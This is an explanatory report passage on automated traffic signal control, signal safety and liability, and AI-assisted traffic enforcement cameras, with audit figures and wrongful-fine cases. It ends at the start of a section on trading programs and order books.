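Using max-pressure control at a few junctions can reduce travel time more than using it at all of them. In a simulation of 33 junctions, a version of the rule cut total travel time by 10.4% when used at eight well-chosen junctions and by 8.2% when used at all 33. The junctions with the longest delays were not necessarily the best ones to choose.

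### Signals that learn by trial and error

With reinforcement learning, a program learns how to choose the next green instead of following a rule someone wrote. It tries different choices in a simulator, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a controller this way for a simulated crossroads. The controller used the number of cars in each lane and how long the current greens had lasted to choose which pair of compatible movements to give a green to next. Its score fell as drivers' delays increased. A filter removed any choice that the signal rules did not allow.

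The controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with a well-tuned actuated signal. Many studies instead compare against fixed-time signals, which are easier to beat. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut simulated delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control and by 34% compared with actuated control.

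Both results come from simulators. Kwesiga and colleagues used a hypothetical crossroads with no right turns. When trained on a single traffic pattern, their controller did worse on very different ones, but training on varied patterns largely solved this.

In *Sim2Signal* (2026), Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues tested other differences between training conditions and those on the street. They trained controllers in one simulator and ran them in a modified one that stood in for the real street, with conditions such as faulty sensors or snow. Performance dropped with every type of mismatch, and it dropped most when a chosen signal change took 20 to 60 seconds to take effect. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, so by the time the lights changed, the queue that had prompted the choice might be gone.

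Methods that predicted the traffic at the end of the delay recovered most of the loss. For the other mismatches, a remedy that helped on one road network could fail on another, and sometimes every remedy made things worse. A controller that worked in a simulator may therefore not work on a city's streets.

| Method | What it tries to achieve | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| SCOOT | Short queues and few stops | At every signal change, in small steps |
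| SCATS | Equally full greens on competing streets | Typically once per cycle |
| Surtrac | Little delay for approaching groups of vehicles | Every second |
| Max-pressure | Moving cars from long queues to short ones | At fixed intervals or once per cycle |
| Reinforcement learning | Whatever its designers reward, such as low delay | Every 10 seconds in the tests by Al Rafi and colleagues |

### Software that changes the lights and software that advises

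Engineers still set the timings of some signals described as "AI traffic lights". Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* describes software from Flow Labs that uses data from connected vehicles to monitor junctions. The software helps engineers retime signals without first sending people out to study the traffic, but the state does not use it to manage traffic in real time.

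Google's Green Light is also advisory. The company uses driving data from Google Maps to work out how a city's signals are timed and suggests changes, such as moving a few seconds of red from one street to another. City engineers decide whether to make them. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit, and engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored the suggestions. They had timed many signals to favour buses or to keep through traffic out of residential streets, while Green Light's suggestions were meant only to reduce how often cars stop. A fully automatic system with the same aim might have undone their work.

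Software controls the traffic lights in Beijing's Tongzhou district in three modes, according to *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. At quiet times, each junction adjusts its own timings. As traffic builds up, the system coordinates the lights along stretches of road so that drivers meet a series of greens. In the rush hour, it coordinates whole areas and diverts some traffic around them.

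Shanghai's police have deployed an AI model at 360 junctions and planned to reach 1,800 by the end of October 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). They describe this as real-time control, but the model also helps with problems that signal timing cannot solve. Near one hospital, it identified a full car park as the main cause of congestion. The remedy was a lane that changes direction with demand, and average speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h.

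### Highway 68: faster main road, slower side streets

California's transport department, Caltrans, switched nine signals on Highway 68 in Monterey County to adaptive control on 4 May 2026, according to its *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026). The county's transportation agency, TAMC (2026), had authorised $1.2 million for a five-year trial of Miovision's system.

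Miovision set limits on the timings with advice from Caltrans, and the system adjusts the lights within those limits. TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026) explains that at peak times the system behaves much like coordinated signals, which take green time from side streets to keep the main road moving. At quiet times the system divides green time more evenly.

The following figures come from TAMC's *SR68 Corridor Operations & Safety Evaluation* (2026).

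| Average delay per vehicle | 6–10 April | 11–15 May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road westbound, morning peak | 62.0 s | 56.8 s | −5.2 s |
| Main road eastbound, afternoon peak | 60.4 s | 54.3 s | −6.1 s |
| Side streets, morning peak | 55.4 s | 65.6 s | +10.2 s |
| Side streets, afternoon peak | 46.3 s | 74.1 s | +27.9 s |

The overall effect on drivers depends on how many use each road. Among the groups in the table, total delay fell in the afternoon only if the main road carried more than about four and a half cars for every car on the side streets. In the morning, a ratio of two to one would have been enough.

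The comparison has weaknesses. Caltrans had resumed testing the adaptive system on 24 March, so the data from the week in April may not reflect the old signals alone. Miovision's traffic counts were also erratic in May and June, and the company was still working on the problem in late June.

Timed drives on 17 March, when testing was paused, provide a cleaner baseline. A westbound drive in the morning peak took 43 minutes 48 seconds that day and 38 minutes 8 seconds on 12 May, but an eastbound drive in the afternoon rose from 28 minutes 56 seconds to 33 minutes 9 seconds. Single drives are weak evidence because traffic varies from day to day. TAMC's averages for the busier direction show a saving of just over four minutes in the morning and just under one minute in the afternoon.

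The longer waits on side streets seem to be a lasting effect. TAMC's *Scenic Route 68 Corridor Improvement Project Update* (2026) compares the spring with June and July, when most school traffic had gone. Morning delay on the side streets still rose by 10% to 55% at seven junctions and fell at only one, by 20%. Drivers made 25 complaints in 2026, 20 of them about side streets and left turns.

TAMC concluded that the system had not increased the road's capacity. It plans to continue the trial while seeking money for roundabouts at three of the junctions. Giving priority to the main road may still be right if most people use it, but the people who set the system's aims and limits have to decide whose time to put first.

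### How large the gains are, and compared with what

Many cities report much larger improvements than TAMC did. The City of Hayward, also in California, reports in *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) that speeds on two roads rose by 20% to 49% after it installed adaptive signals. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* gives an older, smaller improvement for London, measured across far more junctions.

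| Place | Source of the figures | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongzhou, Beijing | Case study summarised by ITU | Fixed-time signals | Speed +15.6%, travel time −32.5% |
| Shanghai, 360 junctions | City police | Not stated | Speed +12.9% |
| Bangkok, 74 junctions | City government | Fixed-time signals | Travel time −10% to −41% |
| Hayward, two roads | City government | Before installation, signal type not stated | Speed +20% to +49% |
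| London, 600 junctions | Validated traffic models | Not stated | Delay −12.8%, stops −4.6% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. A 49% rise in speed cuts journey time by 33%, while a 12.8% cut in delay reduces journey time by less than 12.8%, because delay is only part of it. The two figures for Tongzhou can't describe the same journeys, since a 15.6% rise in speed would cut travel time by only about 13.5%. They may come from different sets of roads.

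The measured gain from a new signal system can depend as much on the old timings as on the system itself. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a tool that retimes signals using data from General Motors cars. In Birmingham, Michigan, the tool cut the time spent at junctions by up to 20% and the number of stops by up to 30%. Liu told Scientific American that he gives these numbers little weight, because the town had fixed-time signals based on old traffic counts. An engineer with fresh counts and Webster's formula might have achieved part of the gain.

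The same caution applies to Google's estimate that Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. These figures are the best results in an estimate covering 70 junctions, most of which had no adaptive signals, and Google chose test sites without complications such as bus lanes and busy pedestrian crossings. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive signals* reports a 51% saving in travel time from trials in the Phoenix area, which is also a best result.

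Most of the reported city figures also leave out the people who may have lost time. On Highway 68, morning speeds on the main road rose from 19.5 to 21.6 mph, and the system would look like a clear success if TAMC had published only its main-road speeds. A convincing evaluation would measure delays for pedestrians and for traffic on every approach. It would also switch the adaptive system on and off in alternate weeks, so that school holidays and changes in traffic affected both sides of the comparison.

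### How many signals are adaptive

Only about 4% to 5% of traffic signals in the United States are adaptive, according to an estimate Aleksandar Stevanovic of the University of Pittsburgh gave Scientific American. In a 2023 survey reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), 36% of state transport districts with signals and 21% of local agencies used adaptive control at some of their junctions. Among those users, 86% of the state districts and 55% of the local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions.

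The share of traffic signals that are adaptive varies greatly from place to place. In Bangkok, 145 of the 578 signals, or 25%, are adaptive. About half of these use an older system with detectors in the road, and the rest use cameras. There seems to be no reliable worldwide figure, but SCOOT alone was used in over 170 towns and cities according to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), and TRL Software now counts over 350.

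Most signals are still not adaptive, partly because of the cost. In 2022 Surtrac cost about $20,000 per junction and a competing system, NoTraffic, about $116,000. The Highway 68 trial works out at about $133,000 per junction over five years. Retiming an ordinary signal requires no new equipment, which partly explains the appeal of software that only advises engineers.

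## What limits a traffic light computer, and who runs it

An adaptive program can extend a green light by a few seconds or keep a side street waiting, but it can't shorten the yellow light. Engineers set that interval and several others in advance. A separate device in the roadside cabinet measures the power going to the lamps and switches the whole junction to flashing lights if conflicting directions get a green light at once.

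### Intervals the program cannot shorten

Every green has a minimum length, and where pedestrians cross at the same time, it has to be long enough for them. Suppose the program gives a side street 13 seconds of green based on car traffic, and people cross the main road during that time. The main road is 15 metres wide, and the engineers allow seven seconds for people to step off the kerb plus one second per metre, which makes 22 seconds. When somebody presses the button, the side street's green lasts at least that long, however few cars are waiting.

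Engineers commonly calculate the yellow from the speed of the traffic:

yellow = t + v / (2a)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed and a is the rate of braking. With a reaction time of 1 second, a speed of 15 metres per second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the yellow lasts 3.5 seconds. A car covers 52.5 metres in that time, which is also the distance it needs to stop (15 metres while the driver reacts and 37.5 while braking). Drivers further away than that can stop, and closer drivers can reach the junction before the red.

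An all-red interval then gives the last car time to clear the junction. A 5-metre car needs about 1.7 seconds to clear a 20-metre junction at the same speed.

A program designed only to reduce delay could shorten yellow lights to save time. In a 50-second cycle with two changes, taking one second off each yellow would free 4% of the cycle. But the Federal Highway Administration's *Yellow Change Intervals* explains that some drivers cannot stop safely if the yellow is too short, and that drivers start to treat it as extra green if it is too long.

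The US national standard is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), whose current edition took effect in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals* reproduces its signal rules with some state additions. The MUTCD recommends a yellow light of three to six seconds and forbids varying its length from cycle to cycle within a timing plan. The all-red period can't get shorter from cycle to cycle either, with a narrow exception for some left-turn signals, but it may get longer if a detector picks up a car that seems about to run the red.

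A traffic signal cannot shorten the yellow light, even for a fire engine. It may cut short pedestrians' crossing time for an approaching train or fire engine, but when it gives a bus priority, it must still leave people the time they need to finish crossing.

### From a fault to a technician

A conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, guards against conflicting green lights. Engineers program it with a list of the movements that may have a green light at the same time. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it can detect a fault even when the controller has issued the right commands.

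Suppose a load switch, the part that sends power to a set of lamps, sticks and keeps the side street's green lit when the main road turns green. The monitor detects voltage on two greens that are not listed as allowed together. Typically within about half a second, it triggers relays that disconnect the lamps from normal control and connect them to a flasher.

*Signals*, from Florida's transport department (FDOT), requires this switch to flashing lights to be immediate, without a yellow first. A driver with a green may suddenly face a flashing red, which is dangerous, but less so than leaving both streets with a green. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, so that all drivers have to stop before entering the intersection.

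The junction is now safer but slow, and someone has to learn of the fault. If the cabinet has a communications link, it can send an alarm to the control centre. Otherwise the city may depend on a call from a driver or a police officer. The Government of Ontario's *Minimum Maintenance Standards for Municipal Highways* (2002) set a standard of sending a repair crew "as soon as practicable" after the municipality learns of the fault, with no fixed number of hours.

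The lights keep flashing until a technician fixes the problem. Under the MUTCD, switching off the controller or the monitor must not end the flashing, so nobody can bypass the monitor by unplugging it. In this case, the technician replaces the load switch and resets the monitor. The flashing red lights then become steady, preferably for at least six seconds, before the main road gets a green light.

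Monitors can fail too, so Ontario's standard is to test them every five to seven months. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) calls for a technician to apply voltage to each conflicting light in turn while a police officer directs traffic. It warns that a monitor that measures voltage wrongly or malfunctions in extreme temperatures may still pass. Washington State's transport department (WSDOT, 2024) removes the monitor and connects it to a machine that simulates the faults.

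### What people in the control centre do

Control-centre staff have most of their influence before the program acts, or after they have seen the results.

| When | What people do |
|---|---|
| Before the program acts | Choose its aim, set the shortest and longest greens, decide which movements may run together, prepare plans for events and road closures |
| While it acts | Watch alarms and cameras, impose a prepared plan, send technicians, ask the police to direct traffic |
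| Afterwards | Investigate complaints, compare delays, retime signals |

MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), from a planning body in the Kansas City area, describes operators who can order a different signal plan after an accident or during roadworks. Suppose 3,000 cars leave a stadium after a football match. An adaptive program would adjust only gradually, but an operator who knows when the match ends can start a plan with a long green for the exit road before the queue forms.

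The *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) explains that staff also use cameras to investigate complaints and check that a repair has worked. They can change timings from their desks if there is a communications link; otherwise a technician has to drive to the junction. The MUTCD recommends that only authorised people change timings and that the agency keep a record of every change.

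Signals need retiming even when nothing has broken. The City of Alexandria's *Intelligent Safety Systems* traces the Virginia city's adaptive signal project to navigation apps, which began sending drivers down different streets and made traffic harder to predict. The city's existing signals run on fixed timings. Adaptive control will take over some of the routine adjustments, but staff will still have to decide whether the new traffic belongs on those streets.

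### Faults the monitor does not catch

A conflict monitor checks voltages, so it can miss a fault that leaves them normal. In a lawsuit in New York State, Dylan Duncan alleged that a pipe holding a signal had broken and let the signal turn by 90 degrees, so that drivers on both streets saw a green. The monitor would have detected power on one street's green and the other's red, which is the normal pattern. The *Knowledge Base* of Jefferson County, Colorado, notes that strong winds and accidents occasionally turn signals this way. Voltage on a wire also doesn't prove that its lamp is lit, though some newer cabinets measure the current as well.

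If a broken detector registers cars that aren't there, an empty street keeps getting green lights. If it misses a car, the driver may wait indefinitely. The monitor doesn't catch either fault because neither produces conflicting greens. Bad data can also cause an adaptive program to time signals badly across a whole area, and ITU lists incomplete or inaccurate data and unusual conditions as the remaining limits of Tongzhou's system. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in the networks that connect traffic signals.

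The monitor's list may allow dangerous movements. At many junctions, turning cars get a green light at the same time as the pedestrians or cyclists whose path they cross, and the drivers are supposed to give way. Engineers have entered these movements as compatible, so the monitor does not register a conflict.

A power cut can disable the signals and the monitor together, and no city has enough officers to direct traffic at every signal. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the dark signals were a main cause of citywide gridlock, the police had to direct traffic by hand, and the emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

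The outage also disrupted Waymo's driverless taxis. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before moving. Waymo said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several others stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

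Batteries can keep a signal running for hours, and a crew can plug a generator into some cabinets, though both cost money. The MUTCD recommends backup power for signals that respond to trains, where a dark junction could leave cars stuck on the tracks, but it does not require batteries everywhere.

### Whose delay counts

A junction can be safe and still treat some people badly. Suppose a program could extend the main road's green light by 10 seconds. Five more cars would get through, each avoiding a 30-second wait, but a bus carrying 40 people on the side street would have to wait 10 seconds longer.

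| What the program counts | Waiting avoided on the main road | Waiting added on the side street | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 5 × 30 = 150 seconds | 1 × 10 = 10 seconds | Extend the green |
| People, at 1.3 per car | 6.5 × 30 = 195 seconds | 40 × 10 = 400 seconds | Change on time |

The program can do the arithmetic correctly in both cases, but somebody has to choose which row to use. Pedestrians may appear in neither row, as with Surtrac in Pittsburgh.

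Counting people is usually fairer than counting vehicles, but a system that did only that would always favor a busy street over a quiet one. A blind or elderly person may also need more time to cross than average. Engineers sometimes want to delay traffic, for instance to slow cars near a school. Aleksandar Stevanovic told Scientific American that "in one hour, you can have five different goals".

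The choice can also put districts in conflict, as when Manchester's engineers protect residential streets from through traffic. Tongzhou's rush-hour diversions may be the best use of the roads, but they put more cars on other streets.

The MUTCD recommends reviewing whether a signal's timing program meets the needs of "all forms of traffic", but it gives no formula for weighing those needs against each other. A road authority could at least publish the weights it uses, so that residents could debate those weights without having to infer them from how long the lights stay red.

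### Who answers for a crash or an unfair plan

Responsibility normally starts with the public body that runs the road. In Britain, each local authority is responsible for its own equipment, according to UKRLG's *Management of Electronic Traffic Equipment*. The MUTCD advises American agencies to decide who will maintain the hardware, the software and the timing plans before they install a signal.

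American courts often treat bad traffic planning differently from bad maintenance. The leading New York case began in 1955, when two cars collided at a Buffalo junction and one crushed Pauline Weiss against a fire hydrant. A jury blamed the city for leaving only four seconds between one street's green light and the other's. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), the New York Court of Appeals overturned the verdict because the city had studied the traffic before choosing that interval, and the lights had changed an estimated 1.5 million times without a recorded accident.

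Under *Weiss*, a city is liable for a signal plan only if the plan "was evolved without adequate study or lacked reasonable basis". The judges did not want juries choosing between experts' opinions on timing. But they held that a city must keep reviewing its plan, so a series of crashes or a change in traffic can make an interval indefensible even if it was reasonable at first.

The protection has limits. A cyclist died at a Manhattan junction where turning cars and bicycles had a green light at the same time. In March 2026 an appeal court let the claim against the city go forward because the city's part in designing that arrangement was a question for trial (New York courts, *Cook v Silva*). In January 2026 another New York court revived a claim over a temporary pedestrian signal. The injured person did not need to show that the city had received written notice of the defect, and expert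 evidence suggested the city might have created it (New York Appellate Digest, 2026).

When a signal breaks down, the authority's liability depends heavily on what it knew. In *Kirton v. City of New York* (2025), decided by the Appellate Division, First Department, the city avoided liability for a crash at a failed signal because it learned of the failure from a citizen's complaint more than an hour after the accident. The plaintiffs argued that the signal's computer would have alerted the city, but had no evidence that it received an alert. A city with working alarms would find that defence harder to use, but would have a better chance of preventing the crash.

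In *Duncan v Town of Greece* (2025), the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reinstated Duncan's claim over the rotated signal, even though the county had shown that it did not know about the fault. The court did so because questions remained about whether the county had maintained the junction properly or created the danger itself.

Colorado law protects public bodies from many lawsuits, but not when they fail to repair a traffic signal that shows "conflicting directions". A driver named Sandoval faced a blank signal in Colorado Springs while a driver on the cross street had a green. The city argued that the signals did not conflict, because Sandoval could have treated the blank one as a stop sign, and an appeal court agreed (Colorado Politics, 2025). In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court held that the signals did conflict (summarised in Colorado Lawyer's *Sandoval v. City of Colorado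 Springs*, 2026). This reading is more sensible, because the driver with the green cannot know that the other signal is blank.

Private firms can be liable too. In *Bolte v. City of New York* (1967), New York's Appellate Division reviewed a jury verdict against both the city and the company that maintained a signal, which delivery trucks had repeatedly knocked out of position. The court noted that a jury could find the company negligent on the evidence. A software vendor might also face a claim if its program did not stay within a limit the engineers had set, though its contract with the city would affect who finally paid. Individual engineers matter in these cases mainly because their studies and records show whether the authority acted reasonably.

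None of these rulings concerns a signal timing that an adaptive program set by itself. Nobody studies each green light in advance, so under *Weiss* a court would probably ask whether officials had properly studied the program's aim and limits. The duty to keep reviewing the plan would then matter more, and the program's logs could be evidence of what the city had reason to notice.

If a plan causes long waits but no injury, a lawsuit is unlikely to help. The EU's AI Act covers some AI used as a safety component in road traffic, but a long red light is not normally a safety failure. People who think a plan is unfair usually have to complain to the road authority or the politicians who oversee it, as drivers did on Highway 68.

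## Cameras that detect driving offences

Enforcement cameras can lead to a fine and perhaps the loss of a licence for an individual driver, whereas a badly timed light delays everyone at a junction. Speed cameras measure a vehicle's speed and compare it with the limit. Newer cameras photograph people through the windscreen, and software checks the images for a phone in the driver's hand or an unfastened seatbelt. This is harder than detecting speeding because the software has to interpret a picture.

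### From photograph to fine

The Australian state of Victoria mounts phone and seatbelt cameras on trailers and moves them between sites. According to *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the state's auditor-general (VAGO), the cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software from the contractor, Jenoptik, scans each picture for an offence.

The Dutch police, for example, use a system called MONOcam. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register on overheid.nl, the program finds a number plate, then the windscreen that belongs to it, and then searches the driver's side for hands, phones and phone holders. Programs of this kind typically give each detected object a score, such as 0.8 for a probable phone. As with a risk score, somebody has to choose the cut-off above which an image goes to a person.

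In Victoria the system deletes the images that the software rejects, without human review. A Jenoptik employee takes a first look at the rest, and a team leader checks that the session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place. Two employees then judge each image independently, and if they disagree, a team leader decides. Victoria Police receives the images that still seem to show an offence, along with some doubtful ones, and decides whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest a fine in court.

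### The arithmetic of rare offences

Most drivers are not breaking these laws when they pass a camera, so even an accurate model flags many innocent people. Suppose that 2,000 of 1,000,000 images show an offence. A model that catches 95% of the offences and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other images would flag 1,900 images that show an offence and 4,990 that don't. Only 28% of the 6,890 flagged images would show an offence.

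The share of flagged images that show a real offence depends heavily on how rare the offence is. If drivers improved and only 500 images in the million showed an offence, the same model would flag about 5,470 images, and about 9% of those flags would be correct. Fewer offences would therefore make the reviewers' task harder, because more of the images they check would be false alarms as a share of the total.

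In the first example, reviewers have to reject nearly three of every four images they see. If one reviewer wrongly accepts 2% of the innocent drivers, about 100 of them are fined. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that to two if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, but they usually aren't, because two people are likely to misread the same image. If the second reviewer accepts half of the images that the first wrongly accepted, 50 innocent drivers are still fined.

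### What reviewers reject in Queensland and Victoria

Queensland has used phone and seatbelt cameras made by Acusensus since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The table compares the counts in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) with VAGO's. Some Victorian numbers are approximate because VAGO gives them per 1,000 vehicles.

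| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software scans | 208.4 million assessments | 31.4 million vehicles |
| Company staff review | 2.7 million | About 4.6 million |
| State staff review | 137,000 | About 220,000 |
| Fines | 114,000 | 188,493 |

The first row counts different things in the two states, since Queensland's software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt. The later stages are similar in both states, with the company's reviewers passing on about 5% of what the software had flagged and about 4% of flagged cases ending in a fine. The software spares people from looking at most of the pictures. In Queensland it removed 98.7% of the work, and the auditors explain that the state deliberately keeps the number of human reviews high while the software's accuracy improves.

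A company reviewer who approved every image would be wrong about 19 times in 20, and colleagues would soon notice. But state employees in Queensland fined the driver in 83% of the cases they received, so a reviewer at this stage might come to expect an offence and look less carefully. Queensland requires two people at its revenue office to review each case, which helps if the second doesn't defer to the first.

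Neither set of counts measures how many fines were wrong. Queensland's count of 114,000 includes fines that the state later withdrew, and some drivers probably paid without checking the photograph. The transport department checks weekly that the software's results agree with human assessments. These audits will detect when the software starts to disagree with its reviewers more often, but not when both make the same mistake.

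The audit office mainly criticised the transport department's risk management. The department had never carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024, so it did not know whether it had identified every risk. In *Privacy concerns raised over unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*, Smy presented the audit as a warning that fines may be unfair and may breach privacy laws. The auditors' conclusion was milder, crediting the programme with human review, privacy safeguards and regular oversight, and asking the department to check whether these were enough.

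### Wrongful fines that passed review

In November 2023, Tim Hanssen, a Dutch driver who builds image-analysis software, received a fine of €380, plus a €9 fee, for holding a phone at the wheel. He looked up the photograph and saw that he was scratching his head with an empty hand. A person had checked the picture and approved the fine, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. If most of the training pictures with a hand beside the ear also show a phone, a model may learn to treat the hand as evidence of a phone, and a reviewer who only glances at the picture can make the same inference.

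Another Dutch driver, Floortje, was on her way home from having a wisdom tooth removed when a camera photographed her holding an ice pack to her face. The fine arrived in her boyfriend's name because she had borrowed his car, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025). The camera had identified the car, not the driver. She said the photograph showed her phone in its holder and a much larger object in her hand, according to PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver*.

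Queensland fined a driver called Anthony A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap, although he had mounted it on the windscreen. The state withdrew the fine after a motoring website investigated, Mulach reported in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* Under the process the auditors describe, three people should have approved the picture used to fine him.

These cases show that several reviewers can miss an error that is obvious to the person in the picture. They can't establish how often review fails, since they came to light because the drivers checked the evidence and were willing to complain. Two of them also rest largely on the driver's account. Unless review improves, the number of such errors will grow with the number of photographs. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that Dutch prosecutors expected fines to rise significantly when new phone cameras began operating around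 the clock in April 2025.

### Speed cameras and the wrong limit

Measuring speed requires much less interpretation. If a car takes 60 seconds to travel the 2 kilometres between two cameras, its average speed is 120 km/h. Other cameras measure speed at a single point, often with radar. But an accurate measurement proves an offence only if the system compares it with the right limit.

On some English motorways and major A-roads, the speed limit changes during the day and is shown on electronic signs. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, disclosed in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) that its cameras had sometimes lagged behind the signs. The law firm Irwin Mitchell gives an example in *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025). A driver is travelling at 40 mph under a 40 mph limit when the sign changes to 50. The driver speeds up,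 but the camera still applies the old limit and records an offence.

The fault caused about 2,650 false activations between 2021 and 2025, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras. That is about 0.04%, far below the error rate of the phone-detection software, and not every activation led to a penalty. The low rate also made the fault hard to find, because a random check of 1,000 activations would on average have included fewer than one false activation. The police decide whether to prosecute after examining the evidence, according to the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But an officer who sees a clear picture and a correct speed has little reason to suspect that the recorded limit is out of date. Comparing the time of each activation with the time the sign changed would be a far better check than re-examining the photograph.

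National Highways learned of a problem in January 2025. It told the Department for Transport in September, after somebody challenged a speeding offence on the M5, and by mid-October it knew that the fault was national. On 17 October it had its supplier stop sending data from the variable speed limits to the police. The public heard nothing until December. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament, the minister, Lightwood, said that the government had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement before an approved fix was ready. The delay may have kept some drivers from speeding, but it left people with wrongful points on their licences unaware that they had grounds to object.

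Police chiefs then cancelled cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of drivers no longer had to attend speed awareness courses, though most had presumably been speeding. A small error can lead police to drop many valid cases if nobody can quickly tell which ones it affected.

An independent review later identified ten missed opportunities to control the problem. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes its finding that limited use of data and wrong assumptions about the cause had delayed the response. In November 2026 the government announced that testing had uncovered a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the official certification they needed for enforcement use, and National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra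 Mobility. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that all 154 cameras are now switched off.

Cameras that enforce fixed speed limits can also produce many errors. In Ireland, faults in two static cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, as Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG*. All 154 English cameras together produced about as many false activations.

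### Do the cameras make roads safer?

Victoria's government still does not know whether its phone and seatbelt cameras prevent crashes. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) found that the responsible department collected no figures on crashes linked to phones or seatbelts before the programme began, and existing crash records do not reliably identify those causes. Total road deaths rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but many other things affect that number, and it might have risen further without the cameras.

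The evidence on whether the cameras change behaviour is mixed. The share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt laws fell by about a third, from 0.69% in July to September 2023 to 0.47% two years later. The department had expected the rate to halve roughly every year, which would have brought it to about 0.17%. In surveys in both 2022 and 2024, 52% of people admitted using a phone while driving. An outside evaluation found that the cameras catch offences on a large scale but change offenders' behaviour less than a fine from a police officer or a court appearance does. Its second phase, on crashes and injuries, is due in May 2027.

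The safety case for speed cameras is stronger because slower cars stop sooner and hit less hard. Cutting a car's speed by 10% reduces its kinetic energy by 19%. Before-and-after studies have generally found fewer crashes near speed cameras, but such comparisons can exaggerate the effect. If a road that normally has four crashes a year has eight by bad luck and gets a camera, the number will probably fall the next year even if the camera does nothing. Before-and-after comparisons of Victoria's phone cameras will have the same problem, since police chose most of the sites for their crash history.

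### Privacy and the burden of appeal

More than 99% of the vehicles photographed in Victoria did not lead to a fine. State rules therefore require images to be deleted within 24 hours if the software rejects them and within 30 days if a person later does, with up to six months allowed for monitoring. VAGO found that the department had kept some images too long and that Jenoptik's backups had stored images for seven years, a practice the company ended in February 2026. Keeping some images is useful because the department can only find offences the software missed by checking the images the software rejected. Six months should be enough for that. Queensland's system also crops out irrelevant details before the company's staff see an image.

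People have a reason to distrust these cameras because governments earn money from them. Victoria's cameras brought in about A$89 million in their first two years of enforcement, compared with an expected A$81 million. But the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) notes that Victoria Police bears the cost and risk of the case if a driver goes to court, which gives it a reason to be accurate. This works only if enough drivers contest their fines, and someone who has done nothing wrong may still pay if a day in court would cost more than the fine.

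Appeals also work much better against some errors than others. Hanssen could find the mistake in a photograph. A driver caught by England's lagging cameras would have had to remember what a sign displayed at a particular second, perhaps weeks earlier, and persuade the police that an approved device was wrong. The government has promised to refund fines and remove points. For other losses, such as those from losing a licence, the minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that people with evidence of the cost should contact National Highways (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Because the authorities took years to notice the fault, someone who lost driving work in 2022 might need to find payslips from four years ago to recover the money.

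## How a trading program decides and sends an order

A high-frequency trading program sends its orders without anyone's approval, whereas a person checks each suspected phone offence before a fine goes out. At the exchange, another program matches buyers with sellers.

### The order book

An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of orders nobody has yet accepted. The bid is the highest price any buyer in the book offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will take. Here is part of the book for an imaginary share, in lots of 100 shares.

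| Price | Lots buyers want | Lots sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100.03 | | 8 |
| 100.02 | | 5 |
| 99.98 | 4 | |
| 99.97 | 6 | |

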